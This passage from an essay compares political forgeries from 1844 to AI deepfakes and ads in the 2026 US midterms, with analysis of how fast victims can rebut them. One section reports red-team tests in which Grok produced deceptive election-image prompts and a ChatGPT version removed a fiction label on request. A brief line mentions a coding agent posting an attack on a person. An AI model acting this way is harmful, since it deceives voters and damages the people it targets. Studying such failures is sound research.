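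Other Whig newspapers reprinted the extract. Democrats found Featherstonhaugh's book and published the original passage, which did not mention Polk. Polk won the election, carrying the decisive state of New York by about 5,000 votes, and "roorback" became an American word for a political lie. The branding story appeared about two months before voting began, which gave the Democrats plenty of time to find the book, although the National Park Service's *An 1880 "October Surprise"* mentions the story as an early example of a last-minute trick.

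The Morey letter appeared much closer to an election. In October 1880 a small New York newspaper called Truth published a letter that James Garfield, the Republican candidate for president, had supposedly written to an H. L. Morey of Lynn, Massachusetts. The three-sentence letter implied that Garfield favoured Chinese immigration because it kept labour cheap. Both parties had promised to restrict that immigration, so the letter made Garfield look like a liar.

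The letter came out less than two weeks before the election of 2 November, though accounts differ by a day or two on the date. History News Network's *The Phony Document that Almost Cost a President His Election* gives 20 October and the National Park Service gives 21 October. Another History News Network article describes a picture of the letter filling the front page on 22 October. Democrats distributed half a million copies in less than a week, pasting them on walls, handing them to factory workers and schoolchildren, and translating the letter for voters who did not read English.

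Garfield received the text of the letter by telegraph within hours, but he did not publicly denounce it for days because he was not sure whether he had written it. He sent his secretary to Washington to search his files and asked to see a facsimile. On 26 October, newspapers printed his handwritten denial beside the forgery so that readers could compare the two. Republicans then sent copies of the denial to California on a special train at full speed. By 28 October a New York court was hearing evidence about the letter, and *The Morey Letter*, from Georgia Historic Newspapers, describes a witness named Jewell swearing that Garfield's denial was genuine.

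Garfield won. Detectives never found Morey, and nobody has proved who wrote the letter. The National Park Service faults the forgers for publishing it twelve days before the vote, which gave the Republicans time to investigate and reply. By the reasoning above, the forgers would have done better to publish about five days before the vote.

The people who released the Zinoviev letter left even less time for a rebuttal. On 25 October 1924, four days before a British general election, the Daily Mail printed a letter that seemed to come from Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International in Moscow. It urged British communists to prepare for revolution and suggested that the Labour government's friendlier relations with the Soviet Union would help them. Pickard (2024), writing for a socialist website, thinks British secret services probably concocted it. A Foreign Office historian who investigated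 in 1999 thought it more likely that anti-communist Russian exiles had forged it and that British intelligence officers had leaked it.

The Soviet government called the letter a forgery at once, but few British voters would have taken its word. Newspapers printed the letter alongside a formal protest that the Foreign Office had sent to Moscow, so the British government seemed to be confirming that the letter was real. Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour prime minister, was away campaigning and did not address the letter in a speech until two days before the vote. Labour lost power, and convincing evidence of the forgery took decades to emerge.

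The Foreign Office had received a copy of the Zinoviev letter about two weeks before the Daily Mail printed it. A forger with AI could have written the letter in a minute, but it would still have been published on the same date.

### The Slovak audio and the Connolly video

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Atlantic Council (2024) lists it among cases of people using generative AI to deceive, and reports that a synthetic version of Šimečka also threatened to raise the price of beer.

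Šimečka and the journalist both immediately denied that the conversation was real, and fact-checkers soon reported signs of AI. But Slovakia has a 48-hour quiet period before a vote, when news organisations and politicians are supposed to stay silent about the campaign, so the people best able to spread the denial could not do so freely. Facebook's rules on manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio. Progressive Slovakia came second with 18 per cent of the vote, behind Robert Fico's party Smer with 23 per cent.

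Two years later a fake news bulletin appeared on Facebook three days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025. It showed an AI-generated version of a newsreader from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, announcing that the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, had withdrawn. A synthetic Connolly then confirmed it, and a synthetic political correspondent explained that the election was off and that her rival Heather Humphreys would become president automatically. (The video was closer to an attempt to suppress votes than to character assassination, since quitting a race is no disgrace.)

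The deepfake of Catherine Connolly stayed up for almost 12 hours. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* reports more than 160,000 views on Facebook, and The Irish Post reports nearly 200,000 for a group of videos. The counts probably cover different copies or were taken at different times of day.

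Meta, which owns Facebook, told reporters that it usually removes deepfakes within seconds. It removed this one only after someone outside the company complained. The Irish Times credits an inquiry from another newspaper, and Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* credits the Electoral Commission. Earlier videos from the same account, RTÉ News AI, had stayed up for days, including one falsely reporting that voters had spoilt more than half the ballots.

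Connolly could answer faster than Garfield because she did not need to check anything. She said in a statement that she was "absolutely still a candidate", and anyone could confirm it by watching her campaign. She won with about 63 per cent of first-preference votes.

Even at the higher count of 160,000 views, the Connolly video's reach was not unusual. It had about one view for every 22 registered voters in Ireland, while the Democrats of 1880 printed about one copy of the Morey letter for every 18 ballots cast. But distributing the letter took a national party most of a week, while a single Facebook account drew the video's views in a night.

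### What the results can show about votes

| Forgery | Time before the vote | Convincing denial | Result for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roorback, 1844 | About two months | Within weeks | Won |
| Morey, 1880 | 11 to 13 days | After four to six days | Won narrowly |
| Zinoviev, 1924 | 4 days | Decades later | Lost office |
| Slovak audio, 2023 | 2 days | Within hours, but hard to publicise | Came second |
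| Connolly, 2025 | 3 days | Within a day | Won easily |

The two targets who lost were the two whose denials could not reach voters properly in time. That fits the model, but five cases are very few, and people remember these forgeries partly because the elections were dramatic. Many other late forgeries may have had little effect and been forgotten.

The individual results are also hard to interpret. Connolly led by 38 to 20 per cent in a poll published the week before, so the video might have cost her some votes without anyone noticing. Labour's total vote rose by about a million in 1924, so if the Zinoviev letter hurt the party, it probably did so by bringing former Liberals and people who had not voted before to the Conservatives. Labour had also just lost a vote in the Commons, which led to the election.

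The strongest case for an effect on votes is California in 1880, where Chinese immigration dominated the campaign and Garfield lost by fewer than 200 votes. Almost anything, including the Morey letter, could have changed a result that close. He still won the electoral college comfortably, 214 to 155, though he led the national popular vote by fewer than 2,000 out of nine million.

Measuring a forgery's effect properly requires comparing similar voters who did and did not see it. If it spreads across a whole country in the last few days before a vote, hardly anyone will have missed it, and it usually arrives too late for the final polls to capture its effect.

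A denial is also no use against a late attack that is true. In 1888 a California Republican named George Osgoodby wrote to the British ambassador in Washington, pretending to be an English-born voter called Charles Murchison, and asked which candidate would be better for England. The ambassador recommended President Grover Cleveland. History News Network's *Dirty Campaign Trick* describes how Republicans publicised the reply two weeks before the election to turn Irish voters in New York against Cleveland. Cleveland, who went on to lose New York and the presidency, could not call the reply a forgery because the ambassador had written it.

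### Whether AI speeds up the reply

AI should help victims too. A modern Garfield could search his own correspondence in minutes instead of sending a secretary to Washington, and software can watch for a candidate's name and draft a statement as soon as it appears. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in online safety, including people who work on elections and harassment. They expected attacks to outpace existing defences at first and AI to strengthen the defences later.

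Guilty people also deny things, so someone other than the victim has to confirm that a denial is true, and this is the slow part of a rebuttal. Many people now ask chatbots such questions. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested how well chatbots deal with election falsehoods.

In the first part of the study, researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, using material from the social media accounts of real election deniers. They put claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud to six chatbots (Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek), according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. But half the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error.

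The researchers then tried to make convincing fakes. Most chatbots refused to write a hundred ready-made prompts for deceptive images, but Grok complied. Every image, video and audio tool they tried produced some convincing material, such as a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was labeled as fictional, but a faster version removed the label on request.

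Finally, the researchers showed the chatbots the fakes and asked whether they were authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, says the chatbots sometimes attributed a generated picture to a real photographer or tied it to a real event.

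A California law that took effect on 2 August 2026 requires large AI companies to put hidden labels in the images their tools make. When the Brennan Center tested chatbots again, Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most did not check for the labels. Norden names Gemini as the exception. One company's tool often cannot read another's labels, and an attacker who runs an open model at home can omit the labels.

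The safeguards against making fakes did not improve much either. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reran the spring tests on six image generators in October and found real progress only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures.

Other tests have produced results similar to the Brennan Center's. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), a study for the media-rating company NewsGuard, found that three leading chatbots failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora in 78 to 95 per cent of prompts once the watermark was removed. A second NewsGuard study, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), found that specialised detectors also mistake real images for fakes. The five it tested judged 13 per cent of authentic images to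 be AI-made overall, and one did so 40 per cent of the time. A politician caught in a real photograph could therefore try different detectors until one labelled it AI-made.

A chatbot that wrongly calls a forgery authentic lengthens R, at least for the people who ask it. That may not be many people. Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 per cent of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

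The good results in the first part of the Brennan Center study are less reassuring for the victim of a smear, because claims about rigged machines have circulated for years and chatbots can draw on plenty of published rebuttals. A new accusation against one candidate has no published rebuttals yet. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put several false stories to chatbots before and after publishing articles about them. After publication, some chatbots used the articles to correct themselves, while others kept repeating the falsehoods. So a chatbot may spread a rebuttal quickly, but a person usually has to establish the facts first.

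### When speed changes the attacker's sum

For an election, faster forgery matters mainly to an attacker who decides late or wants to respond to that day's news. It matters more when the deadline is set at short notice. Suppose a school will choose a new head teacher in ten days, and a rival wants to send the governors a forged recording of the favourite. He can't do this at any price if a convincing forgery takes three weeks to arrange, but if it takes twenty minutes, he can do it on the last evening. The favourite may lose the job without ever learning of the recording, and so never have a chance to deny it.

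A false report that moves a company's share price can leave even less time for a rebuttal. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old Californian who had lost money betting against the technology company Emulex, sent out a fake press release saying that its chief executive had resigned and that regulators were investigating its accounts. News services repeated it, and the shares lost about 60 per cent of their value within minutes. Emulex denied everything and the price recovered most of its losses the same day, but Jakob had already traded and made about $240,000. The FBI arrested him within a week, and he went to prison. He did this without AI, and a quick and successful rebuttal did not stop him from profiting. Similarly, when a rumour sets off a riot, a correction the next morning does not undo the damage to the house of the person it named.

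Speeding up an attack matters much less when there is no deadline. Libelles could take months to reach a customer and stayed on sale for years. The reputations Morande attacked would have suffered about as much if *Le Gazetier cuirassé* had appeared a few weeks sooner. Online, attacks and replies both come faster. Scott Shambaugh answered the coding agent's post the same day, and most of the argument was over within weeks.

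An attacker can also publish fakes faster than the victim can disprove them. Suppose he publishes a new fake recording every 20 minutes for eight hours a day, and the victim needs half a working day to disprove each one. After five days he has published 120 recordings and the victim has disproved ten.

Platforms face the same problem when they remove images by matching them against a list of known ones. Kelley and colleagues describe a day in 2023 when the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received a million reports, mostly because of one viral meme. Staff coped only because software could group the copies, which would be harder to do with a million different generated images.

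The victim can respond by denying all 120 recordings in one statement. This takes almost no effort, but a guilty person would issue the same statement, so it convinces fewer people than ten careful rebuttals would. It works better if the victim can show that the recordings come from one source. Meta removed all the RTÉ News AI videos at once by closing the account. An attacker who can get many accounts can avoid this by spreading the fakes across them.

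## Whether reputational attacks have changed politics

A false story can reach millions of people before anyone refutes it without affecting who governs. The most ambitious claim about scandal's political power is that slanderous pamphlets called libelles helped bring down the French monarchy, which historians have debated for decades.

### Libelles and the fall of the French monarchy

Darnton thinks that forbidden books wore away the respect on which the crown depended. French kings claimed to rule by the will of God, and this was harder to believe when a king's mistress had supposedly come from a brothel. The New York Review of Books describes the effect as a slow drip on public opinion. *To Curse and Fume*, The Nation's review of Darnton's 2010 book on slander, reports that libelles took five of the top twelve places in his list of illegal best-sellers.

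Other historians reached similar conclusions from different material. Lynn Hunt argued that obscene pamphlets about Marie-Antoinette expressed a fear of women with political power and damaged the monarchy through its queen. Sarah Maza studied the briefs that lawyers printed during notorious trials. Censors did not vet these briefs, so people could legally buy stories about the vices of the nobility. The most famous of the trials, in 1786, concerned swindlers who had persuaded a cardinal that he was secretly buying a diamond necklace for the queen. According to The Nation, the historian Vivian Gruder questioned this approach in 2002 and named it the "pornographic" interpretation of the Revolution.

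Burrows objects that the pamphlets about Marie Antoinette came too late to help cause the French Revolution. In *Blackmail, Scandal, and Revolution* he proposes that hardly anyone in France could get them before July 1789, because royal agents had paid to suppress whole editions. History News Network's *Libelled or a libertine?* reports that the agents destroyed most of what they bought and kept a few copies in a depot in the Bastille, which the crowd broke into on 14 July.

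Burrows's evidence includes the number of copies that survive in libraries, since a pamphlet that sold widely should have left more of them than one that the government bought in bulk. It also includes the history of the copies now in French archives. If a copy of a pamphlet dated 1783 came from the Bastille's store, it proves only that somebody printed it and the police got hold of it, not that people were reading about the queen's lovers that year. Burrows calls his conclusion a hypothesis.

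The survival figures are the weaker part of Burrows's case. People had good reason to burn or hide an obscene pamphlet about a living queen, so few copies might survive even of one that sold well. The archive histories are harder to answer because they remove evidence historians had used to show that the pamphlets circulated, so Burrows's opponents need other proof. They can point out that gossip about the queen didn't need print, but that would make the pamphlets a record of her bad reputation, not its cause. History News Network mentions other reasons people who found the pamphlets in 1789 were ready to believe them, including her lavish spending while the state faced bankruptcy.

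None of this affects the libelles about Louis XV and Madame du Barry, which sold well before the Revolution and about which Burrows makes a separate argument. He finds that the London libellistes had connections to factions at court, and that their books mostly served quarrels between ministers. A book that attacked one minister helped his rivals without questioning the monarchy, and might even have strengthened it by implying that a better minister would put things right. Hardly any of the sixteen writers he studied became Jacobins, the radical revolutionaries.

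That shows what the authors and their patrons wanted, but a bookseller's customer in Montpellier might have known nothing about the faction behind a book. Darnton gives the example of Morande's libelle *Le Gazetier cuirassé*, which attacked a particular government in 1771. By the time of the 1777 edition, that government had fallen and Louis XV was dead, so the same text now read as an indictment of despotism in the previous reign. The publisher added a long supplement on the Bastille's cells and the brutal treatment of its prisoners.

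The best evidence of what French people thought in 1789 supports the sceptics. That spring, communities across France drew up lists of grievances for the Estates General, the national assembly that the king had summoned. According to The New York Review of Books, the writers competed in fawning royalism. They were petitioning the king, so they had reason to flatter him, but a public that had lost all respect for the monarchy would probably have flattered it less. Most of the slander had also targeted Louis XV, who had died fifteen years earlier.

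Darnton's position is more modest than the one his critics usually attack. He admits that he cannot get inside the minds of readers from two centuries ago, since his evidence about them consists of notes in margins, police reports and other fragments. The Nation also quotes him as saying that following a few lives into the Revolution tells a story but does not explain the changes in France as a whole.

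The French government's efforts to suppress the libelles may have done more harm than the libelles themselves. Burrows argues that pursuing writers in London confirmed France's image as a despotism, both abroad and among its own elite. The New York Review of Books makes a similar point and adds that the agents' adventures made the government look foolish. Just before the Revolution, the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier recommended treating libelles with disdain, arguing that pursuing their authors made those authors think themselves important.

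### The "private lives" of the Revolution

After July 1789 the police could no longer control the book trade, and in 1790 Pierre Manuel published what the old police had collected. His book, *La Police de Paris dévoilée* ("The Paris Police Unveiled"), carried his name and his bookseller's real address. Manuel told readers that he had deposited the original documents at a patriotic club, where any citizen could check them. He presented the book as an exposure of tyranny, but by Darnton's count it devoted 144 pages to assorted vice, 48 to prostitution and 30 to priests in brothels.

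According to the New York Review of Books, this patriotic, humourless slander hurt Louis XVI much more than anything published before 1789. Marie-Antoinette suffered worse. At her trial in October 1793, her accusers alleged that she had molested her son, and the court sent her to the guillotine.

The new press regularly published slanderous biographies of politicians. Darnton raised his count of these "private lives" for 1789 to 1800 from 38 to 42 in his 2010 book, according to The Nation. That is three or four a year, so the end of censorship did not produce a flood of them, though politicians were also attacked in other pamphlets, newspapers and prints. The danger to the victim rose far more than the number of titles. Before 1789 a minister might lose his standing at court over a libelle, but the state hunted its author, whereas in 1793 the author might be working for the people who ran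 the state.

The *Vie secrète de Pierre Manuel* is the clearest case. It described Manuel, a champion of the common people, as a thief and blackmailer who had used his office to get rich. The authorities arrested him on 20 August 1793, and the pamphlet must have appeared later, since it ends with a report of the arrest and the hope that it will deter others. The Revolutionary Tribunal tried Manuel on 12 November, and he died two days later.

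The pamphlet therefore cannot have caused the arrest. It probably did not cause the conviction either, because the tribunal condemned many people who had never been the subject of a secret life. Manuel had sat with the Girondins, the moderate faction that the Jacobins had just expelled from power, and he had tried to save the king's life. The pamphlet was more likely meant to make his death acceptable to Parisians, who had treated him as a hero only the year before, when he publicly defended himself against royalist officials trying to remove him from office. If so, the pamphlet helped the government carry out a decision it had already made.

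### What attack advertising does to voters

Historians cannot test experimentally whether the libelles contributed to the French Revolution, but political scientists can test the effect of a modern attack by showing it to one group of voters and not to another. Most of this research concerns American campaign advertisements that criticise an opponent. These are only loosely comparable to the libelles, because many of them describe a voting record accurately and say nothing about private life.

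The best-known summary of research on negative campaigning is a 2007 meta-analysis by Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner, which pooled 111 studies and found no reliable evidence that it wins votes. Voters remembered attacks better than positive messages and learned slightly more about the campaign from them. Attacks tended to lower opinions of the target, but they usually lowered opinions of the attacker too. They did not reliably keep people from voting, though they slightly reduced trust in government.

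Newer experiments have found that the effects are small. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 real advertisements in 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans, mostly during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, watching one advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero even with that many participants. Attack advertisements and positive ones had about the same effect.

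These averages mostly describe candidates whom voters already knew. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) studied how television advertising affected election results from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties that received different broadcasts. Advertising had a much larger effect in elections for lesser offices, such as state treasurer, than in presidential ones. This fits the experiments in which viewers readily believed a deepfake of a fictional official. An attack does little to change people's minds about a president, but it may be the only thing they know about a candidate for treasurer.

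The type of attack also seems to matter. Kim Fridkin and Patrick Kenney (2011) surveyed voters in 21 American Senate races and found that the most damaging messages were rude ones about something relevant to the job. Libellistes seem to have understood this, as they presented the king's sex life as proof that his mistress and her friends were running the country.

Part of the expected penalty for running a negative advertisement is the loss of reputation, which depends on people knowing whom to blame. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2015) found that a candidate suffered less when a party or an outside group ran the attack, probably because many voters did not connect the group with the candidate. An attack can also help somebody who had no part in it. In an Italian race for mayor with three main candidates, Vincenzo Galasso, Tommaso Nannicini and Salvatore Nunnari (2023) found that a negative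 campaign against the incumbent mostly benefited the third candidate rather than the attacker.

Most of the studies involved advertisements with a named sponsor, whose own reputation could suffer. An anonymous forger does not face that risk, so the finding that attacks do not benefit the attacker may not apply to an unsigned deepfake.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 American midterms

The November 2026 congressional and state elections were the first in the United States in which campaigns used generative video on a large scale. The main source of figures is the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. Its researchers looked for news reports of AI-made advertisements, searched for advertisements with AI disclaimers, and checked the advertisements they already monitored for deepfakes and images that looked AI-made. Their spending estimates came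 from AdImpact, which tracks the advertising market.

| Date of count | AI advertisements found | Spending | Share from the Republican side | Share with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 81 per cent | More than 70 per cent |

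Three 2026 reports from the Wesleyan Media Project provide the May figures (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*), the September figures (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*) and the October total (*GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*). Rogelberg (2026) adds the details in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. After the election, Deck (2026) reported a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, and put the Republican share of the advertisements at 90 per cent.

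The table exaggerates the growth, because in May the project's staff had only just begun checking advertisements for AI, and later counts also reflect a more thorough search. But the growth was real, as 20 of the first 33 advertisements had appeared since the start of April. The early search also relied more on disclaimers and news reports, which would have made labelled advertisements look more common than they were. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame the missing labels on a patchwork of state laws. The project calls all its totals undercounts, because nobody can spot an AI-made handshake that replaces ordinary stock footage.

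Deck's figure of $187 million is more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Wesleyan found less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements in that year's campaigns, so the true multiple could be over 3,700. But the 2024 total was so close to zero that the multiple shows little more than that campaigns had hardly begun using AI advertisements. Wesleyan began tracking these advertisements in 2026 and may have missed some from 2024.

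AI made the pictures cheaper, but campaigns still had to pay for people to see them, and most of the money went to distribution. AdImpact estimates the cost of showing an advertisement on television, streaming services and websites, not the cost of making it. Based on the October total, an average of about $620,000 was spent on showing each AI advertisement, while generating a minute of video costs a few dollars. The total is also modest by the standards of American campaigns. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) reports that the Texas Senate race alone attracted more than $112 million of advertising of all kinds between 8 and 27 September.

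Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that the parties split because of their attitudes to the technology. Campaigns worry about how their own supporters will react, and President Trump had praised AI loudly enough to make Republican voters more likely to accept it. Democratic staff were wary of privacy risks and of losing their jobs to AI, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Wesleyan finds obvious deepfakes more easily than retouched backgrounds, so its figures may miss some quieter use by Democrats, but that could hardly explain a spending split of about 88 to 12 per cent.

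### Parody, invented scenes and invented words

Many of the advertisements were not meant to deceive anyone. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found that some worked more like internet memes than deepfakes. In Ohio, a group supporting the Republican senator Jon Husted showed a lifelike copy of his opponent, Sherrod Brown, as a birthday party guest who will not leave. Shuham (2026), in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, describes him stabbing at a half-eaten cake and pocketing a noisemaker while the hosts grumble. The scene mocked Brown for running again after losing his seat. Few viewers could have taken it as evidence that he had done these things, so it was satire by the test that separates satire from character assassination.

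Other invented scenes came closer to an accusation. An advertisement in the Maine governor's race showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Viewers may have known the meeting never happened and still concluded that somebody had paid the candidate.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, who often spoke about his Christian faith, faced the widest range of techniques. Citizens for Sanity, a political group, posted six AI advertisements about him within several days. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike Talarico says in the street that Jesus was a "radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. The campaign of his opponent, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue on God and gender. The monologue is the closest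 of these to character assassination, because a voter who mistook it for a recording would have been deceived about what Talarico believed.

In a video by the Republican Party's Senate committee, a fake Talarico read out old social media posts that the real one had written. KEYT reports that the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid thought this could still mislead, because seeing a candidate read the posts "lands differently" from seeing them in print, and that he missed the small disclosure when he first watched. The committee also chose the tone of voice and expression with which the posts were read. This kind of selectively true attack is harder to rebut than an invented speech, because the victim has to admit that he wrote the words before he can explain them.

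Talarico answered with his own advertisements. In one he walked through a dark warehouse among television sets playing the attacks, denied being a member of the Chinese Communist Party, and said that the truth about Paxton was bad enough without AI. Another carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, presents this as part of a wider Democratic strategy of using the fakes to portray Republicans as dishonest. Research on backlash gave Democrats some reason to hope that this would work, since the Paxton advertisement came from a named opponent. But denying that he is a communist takes up airtime a candidate could use to present his programme, and Ridout warned that this might be one of the main harms of such advertising.

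### What the midterm results can show

Before the vote, strategists and experts thought the AI-generated advertisements seemed to work, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Afterwards, the judgement was that they had not. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) calls Talarico one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. He still became the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. Republican strategists told NPR, which published the article, that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

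Talarico's victory rules out the fear that a well-funded campaign of fakes would be enough to defeat a strong candidate in a favourable year. It shows much less about whether the fakes reduced his vote, because nobody knows how Texas would have voted without them. If they had cut his margin from six points to four, for example, he would still have won.

The party split makes this problem worse. Republican groups made 80 to 90 per cent of the advertisements, and Republicans did badly almost everywhere, so the targets of AI advertising would have won unusually often even if the advertising had worked. Groups also spend most against opponents who look dangerous, so a candidate who attracts many deepfakes was likely already doing well.

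A survey after the election could not easily settle the matter either. Suppose that in a close race the fakes changed the votes of 0.7 per cent of those who saw them, the average effect that Coppock and his colleagues measured for ordinary advertisements. The usual rule for the number of people needed in each group, for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of size d on a vote split evenly, is

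n ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.007 would take about 80,000 people who saw the fakes and another 80,000 comparable people who did not, far more than an ordinary poll includes. An effect too small for a poll to find can still decide an election, as the California vote of 1880 shows.

For a better test, a campaign could leave its AI advertisements out of some randomly chosen television markets and compare the results, or researchers could use the boundaries between markets, as Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw did. Either method would measure only the effect of AI advertising of the kind that campaigns produced in 2026. Much of it was obviously fake, and its sponsors were usually named. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers preferred advertisements made by people, but that preference is not evidence about how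 an audience responds to a forged recording it believes is real.

Vote counts are also the wrong measure if an attack works by keeping people out of the race. A candidate who withdraws after a forged nude reaches their family does not appear in the election results, nor does someone who decides not to stand because it happened to a colleague. In April 2022, weeks before an election to the Northern Ireland Assembly, a sexually explicit video that falsely claimed to show the candidate Cara Hunter spread on WhatsApp. She stayed in the race and won her seat by 14 votes.

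Candidates like Hunter are closer to the people for whom cheap fabrication matters most. They are known locally, have little money for advertising and cannot expect a national audience for their reply. Wesleyan's figures cover paid advertisements, so they would not include a video sent privately between phones. To find out how many people such attacks keep out of politics, researchers would have to ask local party members who considered standing and decided not to.
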